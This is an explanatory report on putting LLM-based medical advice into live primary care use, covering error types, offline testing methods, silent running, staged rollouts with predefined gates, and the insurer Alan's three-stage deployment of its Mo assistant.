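# Putting AI medical advice into live use in primary care: staged rollout, clinician oversight and monitoring

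## What is AI medical advice in primary care, and what changes when real patients use it?

AI medical advice in primary care is the use of artificial intelligence to answer patients' health questions, or to help clinicians answer them, at the first point of contact with a health service. Some systems write to patients directly, while others give their output to a doctor or nurse, who decides what to do with it. The systems described here use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies to written input. When real patients use such a system, unlike in a laboratory test, it has only what a worried person happens to type, and that person may act on the reply.

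### First contact, and mostly no diagnosis

Primary care includes family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs), practice nurses and out-of-hours telephone services. WHO's *Primary health care*, a page on the European region, describes it as the first place people turn to for advice, treatment and ongoing support. People arrive with symptoms, and often the clinician cannot name the cause that day. *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of how GPs handle this uncertainty, reports that most consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. *Blood test ordering for unexplained complaints in general practice*, a trial protocol, uses a narrower measure and reports that GPs consider the complaint unexplained in 13% of consultations. Most new unexplained complaints pass on their own, but a few are the first sign of something serious.

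GPs deal with this partly by waiting, because whether a symptom fades or grows is useful information. Waiting is risky unless the GP also tells the patient what to expect, what would be a bad sign and what to do if it appears, which clinicians call safety-netting. The GP Roger Neighbour, who brought the term into general practice in 1987, framed it as three questions for the doctor: if I am right, what do I expect to happen; how will I know if I am wrong; and what would I do then?

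*Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 11 studies. Across the six with a low risk of bias, the pain came from the chest wall (muscles, ribs and joints) in 24.5 to 49.8% of cases, and from acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which includes heart attacks) in 1.5 to 3.6%. According to *Managing chest pain patients in general practice*, for each chest pain patient with a life-threatening disease, a GP sees eleven whose cause is not severe. Sending all twelve to hospital would overwhelm the hospital, so somebody has to sort them. An AI that gives advice at this point does part of the sorting, whether or not its makers describe it that way.

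### Five uses

The word "assistant" covers products with quite different risks. What separates them is who sees the output first and who acts on it.

| Use | Who sees the output first | Who acts on it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice chat | The patient | The patient | At 10 pm a father asks whether his daughter's fever can wait until morning, and the AI answers |
| History-taking before a visit | The patient sees the questions, the clinician the summary | Mainly the clinician | A woman with a week-old cough answers questions at home, and her doctor reads the summary before she comes in |
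| Draft replies to messages | The clinician | The clinician, who edits and sends; then the patient | A man asks whether he can drink alcohol with his new tablets, and a nurse corrects a draft answer |
| Background checks on notes | The clinician | The clinician | A doctor enters a prescription for penicillin, and an alert points to an allergy in the record |
| Prescription renewal | The pharmacy, or a clinician who must approve first | The pharmacist, then the patient | A patient on long-standing blood pressure tablets asks for the next three months' supply |

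Advice chat is patient-facing, meaning the AI's words reach the patient directly. The best-described early case is Mo, a chat assistant from the French health insurer Alan. When a member opens a medical chat, Mo restates the concern and asks whether the member would like to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, who built Mo and studied it in *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), added it to a chat service that Alan's GPs had already run for four years, so a doctor was on duty for each conversation.

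An AI that takes a patient's history can also end up giving medical advice, even though history-taking looks safer because a visit follows. Google's experimental system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed patients of a Boston hospital's primary care practice before urgent appointments, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that it also offered them potential diagnoses. In one case AMIE mentioned lymphoma as a possibility, and a clinician judged the exchange somewhat harmful because it might have frightened the patient, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). Any such fright would have come before a doctor could put the possibility in context.

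With draft replies and background checks, a clinician still decides what happens to the patient, and the danger is that the clinician will not pay enough attention. A busy nurse may send a fluent draft without reading it fully, or a doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias. Renewal differs from the other four because its output is close to an action. If no clinician has to approve it, the patient gets the tablets even when the renewal is wrong.

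### What an LLM does, and the errors that matter

An LLM generates its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of its developers' instructions and the conversation so far. The same process can produce true and false sentences in the same tone, so developers add other parts around the model. "AI assistant" here means the whole deployed system, made up of one or more models with their instructions, filters, interface and links to records. Mo, for instance, runs several models in parallel, originally from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and uses different models for different tasks.

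The best-known error is inventing facts, usually called hallucination or confabulation. An assistant may cite a dose that no guideline contains or a test result that the patient never had. In the Boston study, the supervising doctors noted one hallucination across 98 conversations and added clinical clarifications in five. Alan's GPs also had to grade Mo for invented facts, using a form that separates harmless inaccuracies from potentially dangerous ones.

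The same form has a separate heading for missed questions, with "dangerous miss" as the worst grade. A missed question is harder for a reviewer to spot than an invented fact, because every sentence on the screen may be true and the reviewer has to notice what is absent.

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and asked the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. All 64 responses concerned two conditions where the danger lay in how the illness was progressing, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic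 ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, there was no under-triage.

The 52% figure depends partly on the test format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test required a single-letter answer and barred follow-up questions. They ran the basic versions of the same four emergency cases through six other models. Under-triage was 17% in the original exam format and 50% when the models answered a natural message in free text. In every free-text error, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the four-point scale counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on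 something the patient had to check or report. The objection to the measurement is fair, but conditional advice protects only patients who do the checking. Newer models still under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

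Advice can also be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for a sore back, but a bad one if the patient has failing kidneys. AMIE worked without the full medical record or a physical examination, and in a blinded comparison the evaluators rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. Libnanews rightly cautions that AMIE and the doctors did not have the same information. An assistant in live use will often lack the record and the examination too, and the patient may not know which facts to mention.

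### One message, from arrival to outcome

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has an acute coronary syndrome but mistakes it for heartburn. At 9.40 in the evening, she opens her insurer's app and writes that she has had bad heartburn since dinner and that an antacid has not helped. She asks what else she could take, but does not mention that the discomfort gets worse when she climbs the stairs.

Her mistake is common. Many women interviewed for *Symptom recognition and treatment-seeking behaviors in women experiencing acute coronary syndrome* had put their symptoms down to causes such as acid reflux and lost time treating themselves at home. A patient in *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, a Chinese study of heart attack patients, had felt squeezing pain for days and thought it was indigestion. Doctors make the same mistake. *Navigating critical time* quotes a man with three days of severe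 chest pain whose GP prescribed an aluminium syrup for his stomach.

The first safeguard is a scope filter, a rule or model that decides, before the AI assistant replies, which requests it may handle and which go straight to a person. Alan, for example, switched Mo off in psychological emergencies. A filter that looks for the words "chest pain" will let this message through, because she wrote "heartburn". A broader filter would stop it, but would also stop many messages from people who do have heartburn. According to *Heartburn or angina?*, digestive causes make up 8 to 17% of chest pain in general practice.

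The next step is to question the patient. Dutch out-of-hours services use a telephone protocol for chest pain that starts with a check for signs of collapse, then covers the pain's type, duration, severity, course, location and spread, and any accompanying symptoms. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) compared this protocol with two short scores. The Marburg score gives one point each for age (65 or over for women, 55 or over for men), known vascular disease, pain that worsens with exercise, pain that pressing on the chest does not reproduce, and a patient who suspects the heart. The woman in the example gets no points for age or history, and she misses the point for suspicion because she has already decided that it is her stomach. If the assistant asks about exertion and about pressing on the chest, she reaches 2, the cut-off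 that worked best in the Dutch study. Without the question about exertion she stays at 1, so leaving out one question can put a patient below the cut-off. The score is only a modest guide, and at that cut-off it caught 89% of serious events.

A patient's wording can also change the model's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when a case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. They did not test a patient's own wrong guess, which may well have the same effect.

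Suppose the assistant misses the question and drafts a reply about antacids and raising the head of the bed. The developers can have a second model or a fixed rule check the text before it is sent, for instance by blocking any reply on upper-body discomfort that lacks a warning about the heart. A clinician can also check it, and the timing matters. Under sign-off before sending, the woman waits until a doctor has approved the message. Under live supervision, as in Boston, a doctor watches the conversation and can stop it. Under review after sending, as at Alan, she may read the advice at once, and a GP must look at each message within 15 minutes. The GP can then hide the message, take over the chat or phone her, but only a phone call will help if she has already read the advice, put down her phone and gone to bed.

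The reply can include safety-netting by telling the patient to call an ambulance if the discomfort spreads to her arm or jaw, or if she sweats or feels short of breath. A wrong first guess can then still be corrected, provided she reads the advice and believes it. If she writes again, or a GP spots the danger, the remaining safeguard is escalation, which means handing the case to a clinician or an emergency service.

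The last safeguard is to find out what happened to patients afterwards, which is too late to help her but could help the next patient. In a chat log, a wrongly reassured patient who never writes back looks the same as one whose heartburn went away. Manten and colleagues contacted callers at least six weeks later and checked the serious events with their GPs. An AI service that omits this step cannot count the serious cases it missed.

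Telephone services are also the fair comparison for an AI, and their record is mixed. An earlier regional evaluation, reported in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, found that Dutch telephone triage had underestimated the urgency in 27% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome or another life-threatening event. In Manten and colleagues' newer and rather high-risk sample, telephone triage caught 35 of 36 serious events, but it did so by marking 82.5% of callers as urgent. Any system can avoid missing emergencies by sending nearly everyone to hospital, so a claim that an AI assistant missed none means little without the number of people it sent there unnecessarily.

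### Why services want these tools, and how far they had spread by late 2026

The usual reason for using AI medical advice in primary care is a lack of clinicians. Lizée and colleagues cite a projected worldwide shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030 and worsening access to GPs across Europe. An assistant that answers at night, or has the patient's history ready for the appointment, could shorten waits without more staff, but this is still unproven. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at an institute of the Boston hospital that tested AMIE, said that such tools must be shown to be safe and acceptable in real care before anyone evaluates them as a way to reduce workload.

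American health systems nonetheless made plans during 2026 to use AI in virtual primary care. In July, *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Novant Health would offer round-the-clock virtual primary care across the Carolinas, with K Health's AI inside the patient portal. In December, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reported that Tampa General Hospital planned a similar service for early 2027, in which AI will collect each patient's history and symptoms before a visit with a doctor. Companies outside medicine were investing too. Oura, which makes rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced in November that it would buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) described the purchase as a bet that AI will become a new first point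 of contact for health care, and quoted a wearables executive on the prospect of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". These are mostly announcements, which show what hospitals and investors expect much more than how many patients already receive AI advice from their own health service.

Some patients already use AI for health information without waiting for their health services to offer it. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites figures from the health research organisation KFF showing that 29% of patients used AI to find health information in June 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. In a March 2026 KFF survey, 42% of those who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. For them, a general chatbot already serves as an advice chat, but no GP reads the messages afterwards.

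## What can testing show before the advice reaches a patient?

Developers can test an AI assistant on exam questions, old conversations, simulated patients and actors before patients read its advice. This offline testing does not affect anyone's care. A service can also run the assistant on live cases while hiding its output from patients and treating clinicians, which is called silent running. The methods differ in how much of a real consultation they include, and each can find faults only in the parts it includes.

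### Exam questions

A medical exam is the easiest test to run. To prepare Mo, Lizée and colleagues tested every candidate model on more than 800 multiple-answer questions from the French national exam that assigns medical graduates to residency posts. They used the scores to decide whether to include each model in the system, and for which tasks. They chose a French exam to test knowledge of French practice and guidelines. Developers can repeat such a test in an afternoon whenever a supplier releases a new model.

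Exams show whether a model has medical knowledge, and the best models now know more about medicines than most doctors can recall. RxQA is a set of 600 pharmacist-checked questions on active ingredients, interactions and doses. Primary care doctors got 48.3% right from memory and 61.3% with reference books, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The AI co-clinician, an experimental Google DeepMind system designed to support doctors and patients, scored 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search scored 72.7%.

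An exam cannot show whether a model would ask for a missing fact, because the question already contains every fact the answer needs.

Google DeepMind also tested the co-clinician on 98 realistic primary care queries, which are unrelated to the 98 patient conversations in Boston. Doctors who did not know which system had written which answer preferred the co-clinician's in 63 cases and GPT-5.4's in 30, with five ties. The evaluators looked for harmful statements and harmful omissions, and found a critical error in one of the 98 cases. That result is statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 5.5%, so a test of this size cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. At the roughly 130 chats a day that Alan's GPs handled in 2024, a 1% rate would mean more than one critical error a day, and a 0.1% rate about one a week.

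### Written cases and the consumer chatbots

In a vignette test, the model reads a short written description of a patient and says how soon that patient needs care. Independent researchers tested several consumer chatbots this way in 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues drew the most attention for finding that ChatGPT Health missed some emergencies, but they also found that it often recommended too much care. In 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to cases that needed only home care, it recommended more than that, usually a doctor's appointment. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

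Written cases let a researcher change one detail and keep the rest the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood results, the banner appeared in none of the 16. Normal blood results don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. A reviewer reading ordinary chats would struggle to find this fault, because no two real patients differ in only one detail.

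Newer models are not reliably better. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 45 cases ten times each through 22 ChatGPT models. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and the researchers saw no overall improvement from older to newer models. The study covered only one company's models, and o1-mini is now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent products, which differed considerably. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of 50 high-risk breathing questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 and Grok 4.1 in 34. A service therefore cannot rely on test results from a different product.

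Scores on written cases are less reliable than they look. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models an asthma emergency and varied only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to reply with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the original ChatGPT Health cases, the format had the opposite effect. The researchers also asked a physician to judge 15 disputed answers. The physician's choice of care level fell within the test's accepted range in only six, so some of the answers scored as model errors reflect disagreement between doctors.

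Written cases also skip the stage at which a patient turns a vague feeling into a complaint, as when the woman with heart trouble calls it heartburn. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT Health cases were written in the first person but gave exact durations and a count of inhaler puffs, and half of them included measurements such as laboratory values. Someone with medical training had already picked out what mattered. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the prepared case and the raw complaint the "preformulation gap", and argues that under-triage and false reassurance can arise there.

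### Past conversations, cut off where the doctor would reply

Real chats avoid the problem of tidy wording because patients spell and describe their symptoms in their own way. Lizée and colleagues took anonymised conversations that Alan's members had held on its existing chat service, cut each one at a point where a GP was due to answer, and had Mo propose the reply. A physician then checked the reply for behaviour, tone and accuracy.

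The method tests one message at a time. Lizée and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether Mo would gather the information it needed, because a GP had already gathered much of it earlier in the chat. If a GP had asked the woman with heartburn about climbing stairs, Mo would have received her answer without having to raise the question. The test also cannot continue past the point where the chat was cut, because the patient's next message in the archive answers what the GP wrote, which may have little to do with what Mo proposed.

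### Simulated patients

To test whole conversations, Lizée and colleagues had a second LLM play the patient. It worked from a "patient card" that listed the simulated person's age, sex, medical history, underlying illness and circumstances. The card also specified how the LLM should behave in the chat, so the developers could try different personalities and communication styles. The card for the woman in the example might include instructions to insist that dinner was to blame and to mention the stairs only if asked. The developers could also include far more emergencies and rare illnesses than a month of real chats would contain, and no other method on this list can test an assistant on so many emergencies so quickly.

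MIRA is an experimental AI agent that works inside an isolated copy of a hospital record system. It can order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange admissions, choosing from more than 85,000 options. Its developers tested it on more than 500 real emergency department cases, with an LLM playing each patient. MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases on average, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for two papers published in *Nature* that June.

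Emergency patients are a different population from those who write to a GP. Also, the simulated patients' answers matched histories from clinical notes, so they could report only what a clinician had already asked about and written down. Even a good question from the AI could not reveal a symptom that nobody had recorded.

Simulation can still expose faults that don't show up in a single accuracy figure. *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive triage test built from health records, measures how many urgency levels a model is off by, and model rankings change when large errors are given more weight. It also examines whether a model's stated confidence warns of severe errors. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated urgency, while other models reported higher confidence. A service that wanted to send low-confidence cases to a GP would first have to check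 that its model reports lower confidence when it makes severe errors.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) presents a framework for testing patient-facing triage tools during development. It recommends large automated tests early on, to find broad problems with accuracy and under-triage, and simulated conversations closer to launch, to see whether the assistant asks enough questions and communicates clearly. The framework keeps human evaluation as a further layer of oversight, but choosing the evaluators is also a problem. In that study, for example, the non-clinician raters were young, healthy graduate students.

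### Consultations with people playing patients

AI medical advice can be tested with people who play patients, as medical schools have long done when examining students. These people can hesitate, misunderstand and show a sore shoulder to a camera. Google compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in a virtual clinical examination of 100 scenarios, each running over several visits and drawing on British clinical guidance. Nature Asia reports that AMIE matched the physicians in reasoning about how to manage a patient over time, and did better on the precision of treatments and tests and on following guidelines. The guideline result is less surprising because the scenarios reflected the same kind of guidance that AMIE retrieves while it works. The developers said that AMIE needed more work before clinical care.

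The AI co-clinician did less well against doctors. In a randomised simulation with video and sound, ten doctors played patients in 120 telemedicine visits based on 20 invented scenarios. The system corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through shoulder movements to find a torn tendon. The Decoder reports that the system matched or beat primary care physicians on 68 of 140 aspects of the consultation. But the physicians were ahead in all seven broad areas, and their lead was widest in spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations. This is a serious weakness in a first-contact service, because a patient whose warning sign is missed may never reach anyone who could notice it.

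Doctors played the patients in that study, and they know which symptom matters even when they act as if they don't. An actor with a script has a similar advantage. Neither has a reason to withhold information or to stay home instead of going to hospital.

### Members of the public

The most informative offline study tested chatbots with ordinary people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as if they were happening at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others, who had not seen those answers, had listed the conditions that could explain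 each case.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. The control group mostly used a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with an LLM in place of each participant.

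| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models' help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public with the models' help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. They were worse at naming relevant conditions, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the scenario was. On their own, the models got the level of care right little more than half the time, so good conversation alone would not have made them safe.

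The gap in identifying conditions had two sources, and the first was the information people gave the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their score when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the person never added further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited a narrow answer.

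The rest of the loss occurred when the models replied and people had to use what they were told. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and left people to choose. People chose hardly better than chance, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers correct. Inconsistent replies made this worse. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told it was an emergency and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even a correct reply can fail a patient who cannot tell what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of patient-facing triage, gives the example of a reply to someone who feels dizzy. The medical content is relevant, but a lay reader cannot easily find what to do now.

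Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated users also predicted real people's results poorly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the level of care correctly in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people varied. For the level of care, a one-point rise in the simulated users' score went with a rise of between 0.20 and 0.33 points in real people's score. Perfect tracking would have given a one-point rise. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores.

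This is a problem for any service that hopes to rely on patient cards. Simulation is still useful, because an assistant that misses a heart attack when the simulated patient is cooperative has a fault worth fixing. But passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence than failing one.

The study has two main weaknesses. The participants were reading about an illness, without pain or fear, and it is hard to say whether that improved or worsened the results. Printed symptoms are easier to report than felt ones, but a person in real pain may try harder. The models were also old by the time the study was published in February 2026, because Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. They accept that newer models would do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

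Some evidence suggests that the first half of the problem persists. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models from early 2026 a patient's message and let them answer freely. By a rough keyword count, only 37% of the replies contained a direct question to the patient, with a range from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers need new experiments with people to answer this properly. One randomised trial, whose registration appears on Syfrah, compares laypeople who use DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, with others who use a search engine, and measures both against the participants' unaided first guess.

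In *AI in primary care*, three of the Oxford study's researchers told GPs that LLMs work best for now as secretaries and assistants and are not ready for unsupervised use with patients (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026). The study's results support the claim about unsupervised use, at least for the models tested. They are weaker evidence about a supervised service such as Mo, because no participant had a GP overseeing the advice.

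### Silent running

In silent running, the service copies each real patient's case to the assistant as it comes in and stores the reply where neither the patient nor the treating clinician can see it. The clinician works as usual. Reviewers later compare the hidden reply with what the clinician did and, if the service follows patients up, with what happened to them. Follow-up matters because the clinician may have been wrong.

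Suppose Alan's service had received the heartburn message during such a period. The GP on duty asks about the stairs and tells the woman to call an ambulance, while the hidden reply recommends an antacid. The reviewers then find a dangerous miss without her being harmed.

The method also shows the actual mix of requests, including photographs, half-finished sentences and questions about sick notes that test designers did not anticipate. It shows how many messages the scope filter would have passed to a person, how long replies take on a busy evening and whether the link to the patient's medication list works. At 130 chats a day, a service would collect 3,000 cases in a little over three weeks, enough to have a good chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

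Before the test starts, the service has to decide whether a reviewer should alert the GP when the AI's hidden reply warns of an emergency the GP has missed, such as a heart attack. An alert may save the patient if the reviewer reads the reply at once rather than a week later, but the case then no longer shows what would have happened without the AI. The service can accept losing that evidence in emergencies and put the rule in writing.

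Silent running works well for background checks on notes, where the AI produces a single alert from a record that already exists. It works less well for advice chat. If the hidden reply is a good question about exertion, the woman never sees or answers it, and the conversation follows the GP's replies instead. After the first message, the assistant is commenting on a consultation that someone else is leading, as Mo was with the archived chats.

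In every use, the method leaves out how the person receiving the output would have responded. A silent test can show that a system would send 40 alerts a day, but not how many a tired doctor would dismiss unread. Reviewers who find errors in hidden drafts cannot learn whether a nurse would have corrected them before sending. The omission is even larger with patients. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many people failed to name a relevant condition after the model had mentioned it, and reviewers who scored only the model's words would have marked those conversations as successes. A service can find out what people do with the advice only by letting some of them read it. Alan started with its own employees.

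## How is a rollout divided into stages, and why are its windows limited?

A staged rollout extends live use of an AI assistant in steps, with a decision before each step. Alan gave Mo to employees first, which kept its earliest mistakes inside the company, where the developers could easily contact anyone who had received bad advice. But employees know the product, probably want it to succeed, and are mostly of working age. To learn more, a service has to move on to ordinary patients, and it can limit the risk of each step in several ways.

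### What a stage limits

A stage can limit who uses the assistant. A service might leave out children, pregnant women and people over 70 until it has seen how the assistant handles simpler cases. It might also limit the complaints to, say, rashes, coughs and questions about tablets. This second limit can let other cases through, because patients can mislabel their own complaint, for example by reporting heartburn when the problem is something else.

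A deployment window is the period, or the hours of the day, in which the assistant may operate. Daily hours keep the assistant off when no doctor is there to check it, and an end date makes the service decide whether to continue. The service can also offer the assistant to only some eligible patients, such as one in ten, so that its doctors have fewer messages to check. If it picks those patients at random, it can compare them fairly with the rest.

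Finally, a stage can limit what the assistant may do without a clinician's approval. The assistant might begin by collecting histories, then give advice, and only much later renew prescriptions. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot relaxes this limit in phases.

Widening one limit at a time is safer. If a service adds night hours, older patients and a new model in the same week, and the number of poor ratings doubles, nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

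The choice of site matters too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes an AI that screened for diabetic eye disease. It had matched specialists in a large study of past cases, but it failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, disrupting the nurses' work. A first stage in one or two clinics would probably have exposed the problem within days if those clinics had the same lighting and internet as the rest.

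### What a gate has to specify

A gate is a condition, set in advance, that a rollout must meet before moving to the next stage. The service has to write down what it will measure, what result is good enough, how many cases it needs and who decides. It also has to list the events that would send the rollout back a stage.

Suppose a service wants to extend an advice chat from 5% of its patients to 25%. Its gate might require GPs to review 300 completed conversations and judge none dangerous. The medical director decides whether to expand, and the product team cannot overrule her. If the chat then misses even one emergency, the service returns to 5% while doctors investigate.

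The threshold and the number of cases have to be chosen together. If 1% of the assistant's conversations are dangerous, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one and passing this gate. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%. But an assistant with a rate of 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time by chance. A service that finds this too strict can allow one dangerous conversation and require more cases, as long as it decides this before seeing the results.

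A gate without a fixed number of cases is much weaker. If the team checks its results after every 100 conversations and moves on as soon as one batch contains nothing dangerous, an assistant that gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of passing on each batch. Its chance of passing within six batches is more than 90%, without any improvement. Restarting the count is legitimate only if the developers have changed the assistant to fix the fault. The earlier clean cases then no longer count either, because they came from a different version.

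The events that trigger a return need similar care. One death or missed heart attack can justify an immediate stop, but a slow rise in poor ratings needs its own threshold, or staff will get used to it.

### Frameworks borrowed from drugs and surgery

Published frameworks are more useful for the order of the stages than for the thresholds, and they disagree on the number of stages. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists earlier proposals with three to seven phases.

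Several proposals follow the phases of drug trials. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety in a small group, phase 2 tests its efficacy and looks for side effects in hundreds of people, and phase 3 compares it with standard treatment on a larger scale. Clinical Leader (2026) describes a framework by Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and three colleagues that adapts these phases to AI in health systems. Its phases cover safety, then efficacy, then comparison with the existing standard, followed by monitoring.

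The comparison with drugs is helpful mainly because it discourages a service from fully launching an AI assistant on the strength of a good exam score. It is less helpful in other respects, because developers may change an assistant every few weeks, whereas a tablet has the same ingredients in phase 3 as in phase 1. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) describe both similarities to drug trials and differences from them, and stress that an AI's effect depends on its users and setting. Two GPs supervising the same assistant may therefore protect their patients to quite different degrees.

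Surgery is a closer parallel, because surgeons also refine a new operation while they learn to perform it. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) draws on IDEAL, a framework for surgical innovation. In IDEAL's middle stages, surgeons adjust the procedure, track their own learning and see how results vary between patients and between surgeons before running a large trial.

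DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the first small studies in which an AI affects real care, which it compares to phases 1 and 2 of a drug trial. The guideline came from a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries. Its 27 items are meant to show whether the AI is clinically useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. It also defines a system version as the exact state of every component at one moment, so that researchers can link a result to the software that produced it.

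DECIDE-AI is a guide to reporting, so a service could follow all 27 items and still have no rule for when to stop. Vasey and colleagues wrote it for AI that supports human decisions, so it fits a tool that drafts replies better than it fits Mo, whose messages reached patients before a doctor had read them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, comes closer to setting real gates between stages. It recommends testing a frozen version of the model on outside data, then running it silently, then doing small live studies of usability and failures. Only an AI that has passed those gates should go on to comparative trials. The required evidence becomes stronger as the AI's output gets closer to an irreversible action by the surgeon. In primary care, this principle would require stronger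 evidence for renewing a prescription than for writing a draft that a nurse will edit, and stronger evidence for night-time advice than for advice given while a GP is reading along.

### Mo's three stages

Alan put Mo into its medical chat over four months ending in October 2024, when the company covered about 700,000 people. It opened Mo to employees first, then to a small proportion of members. GPs selected and trained to help develop Mo supervised these members' chats. In the third stage, Alan opened Mo to 50% of members, and all the GPs on the chat service supervised it after specific training.

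The last step therefore widened the range of both patients and supervisors. Doctors who help to develop an AI may watch it more closely than colleagues who find it added to their shift, so the third stage tested the supervision more realistically. According to Lizée and colleagues, each stage lasted until Mo reached "defined safety and stability milestones". They do not publish the milestones, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mo passed easily or narrowly, how many cases each decision was based on, or what would have sent it back.

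Alan's chat service ran from 7 am to midnight, but Mo operated only from 9 am to 11 pm, and only in chats addressed to GPs in France. If Mo sent a message just before 11 pm, a GP was due to review it by about 11.15 and then had about 45 minutes to speak to the patient before the service closed.

The GP had 15 minutes to give each message one of four ratings. The lowest rating hid the message and required the GP to take over. Once a GP had stopped Mo, it could not resume. After Mo's part in each conversation ended, the GP had to read the whole conversation, grade it and write to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

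### Three weeks of results

The evaluation ran from 30 September to 20 October 2024. During Mo's hours, patients started 1,566 conversations, and Mo classed 640 of them (41%) as out of scope. These concerned insurance or administrative matters, or showed signs of mental distress. The remaining 926 went into a randomised comparison, in which 474 patients were offered Mo first and 452 went to a GP as usual.

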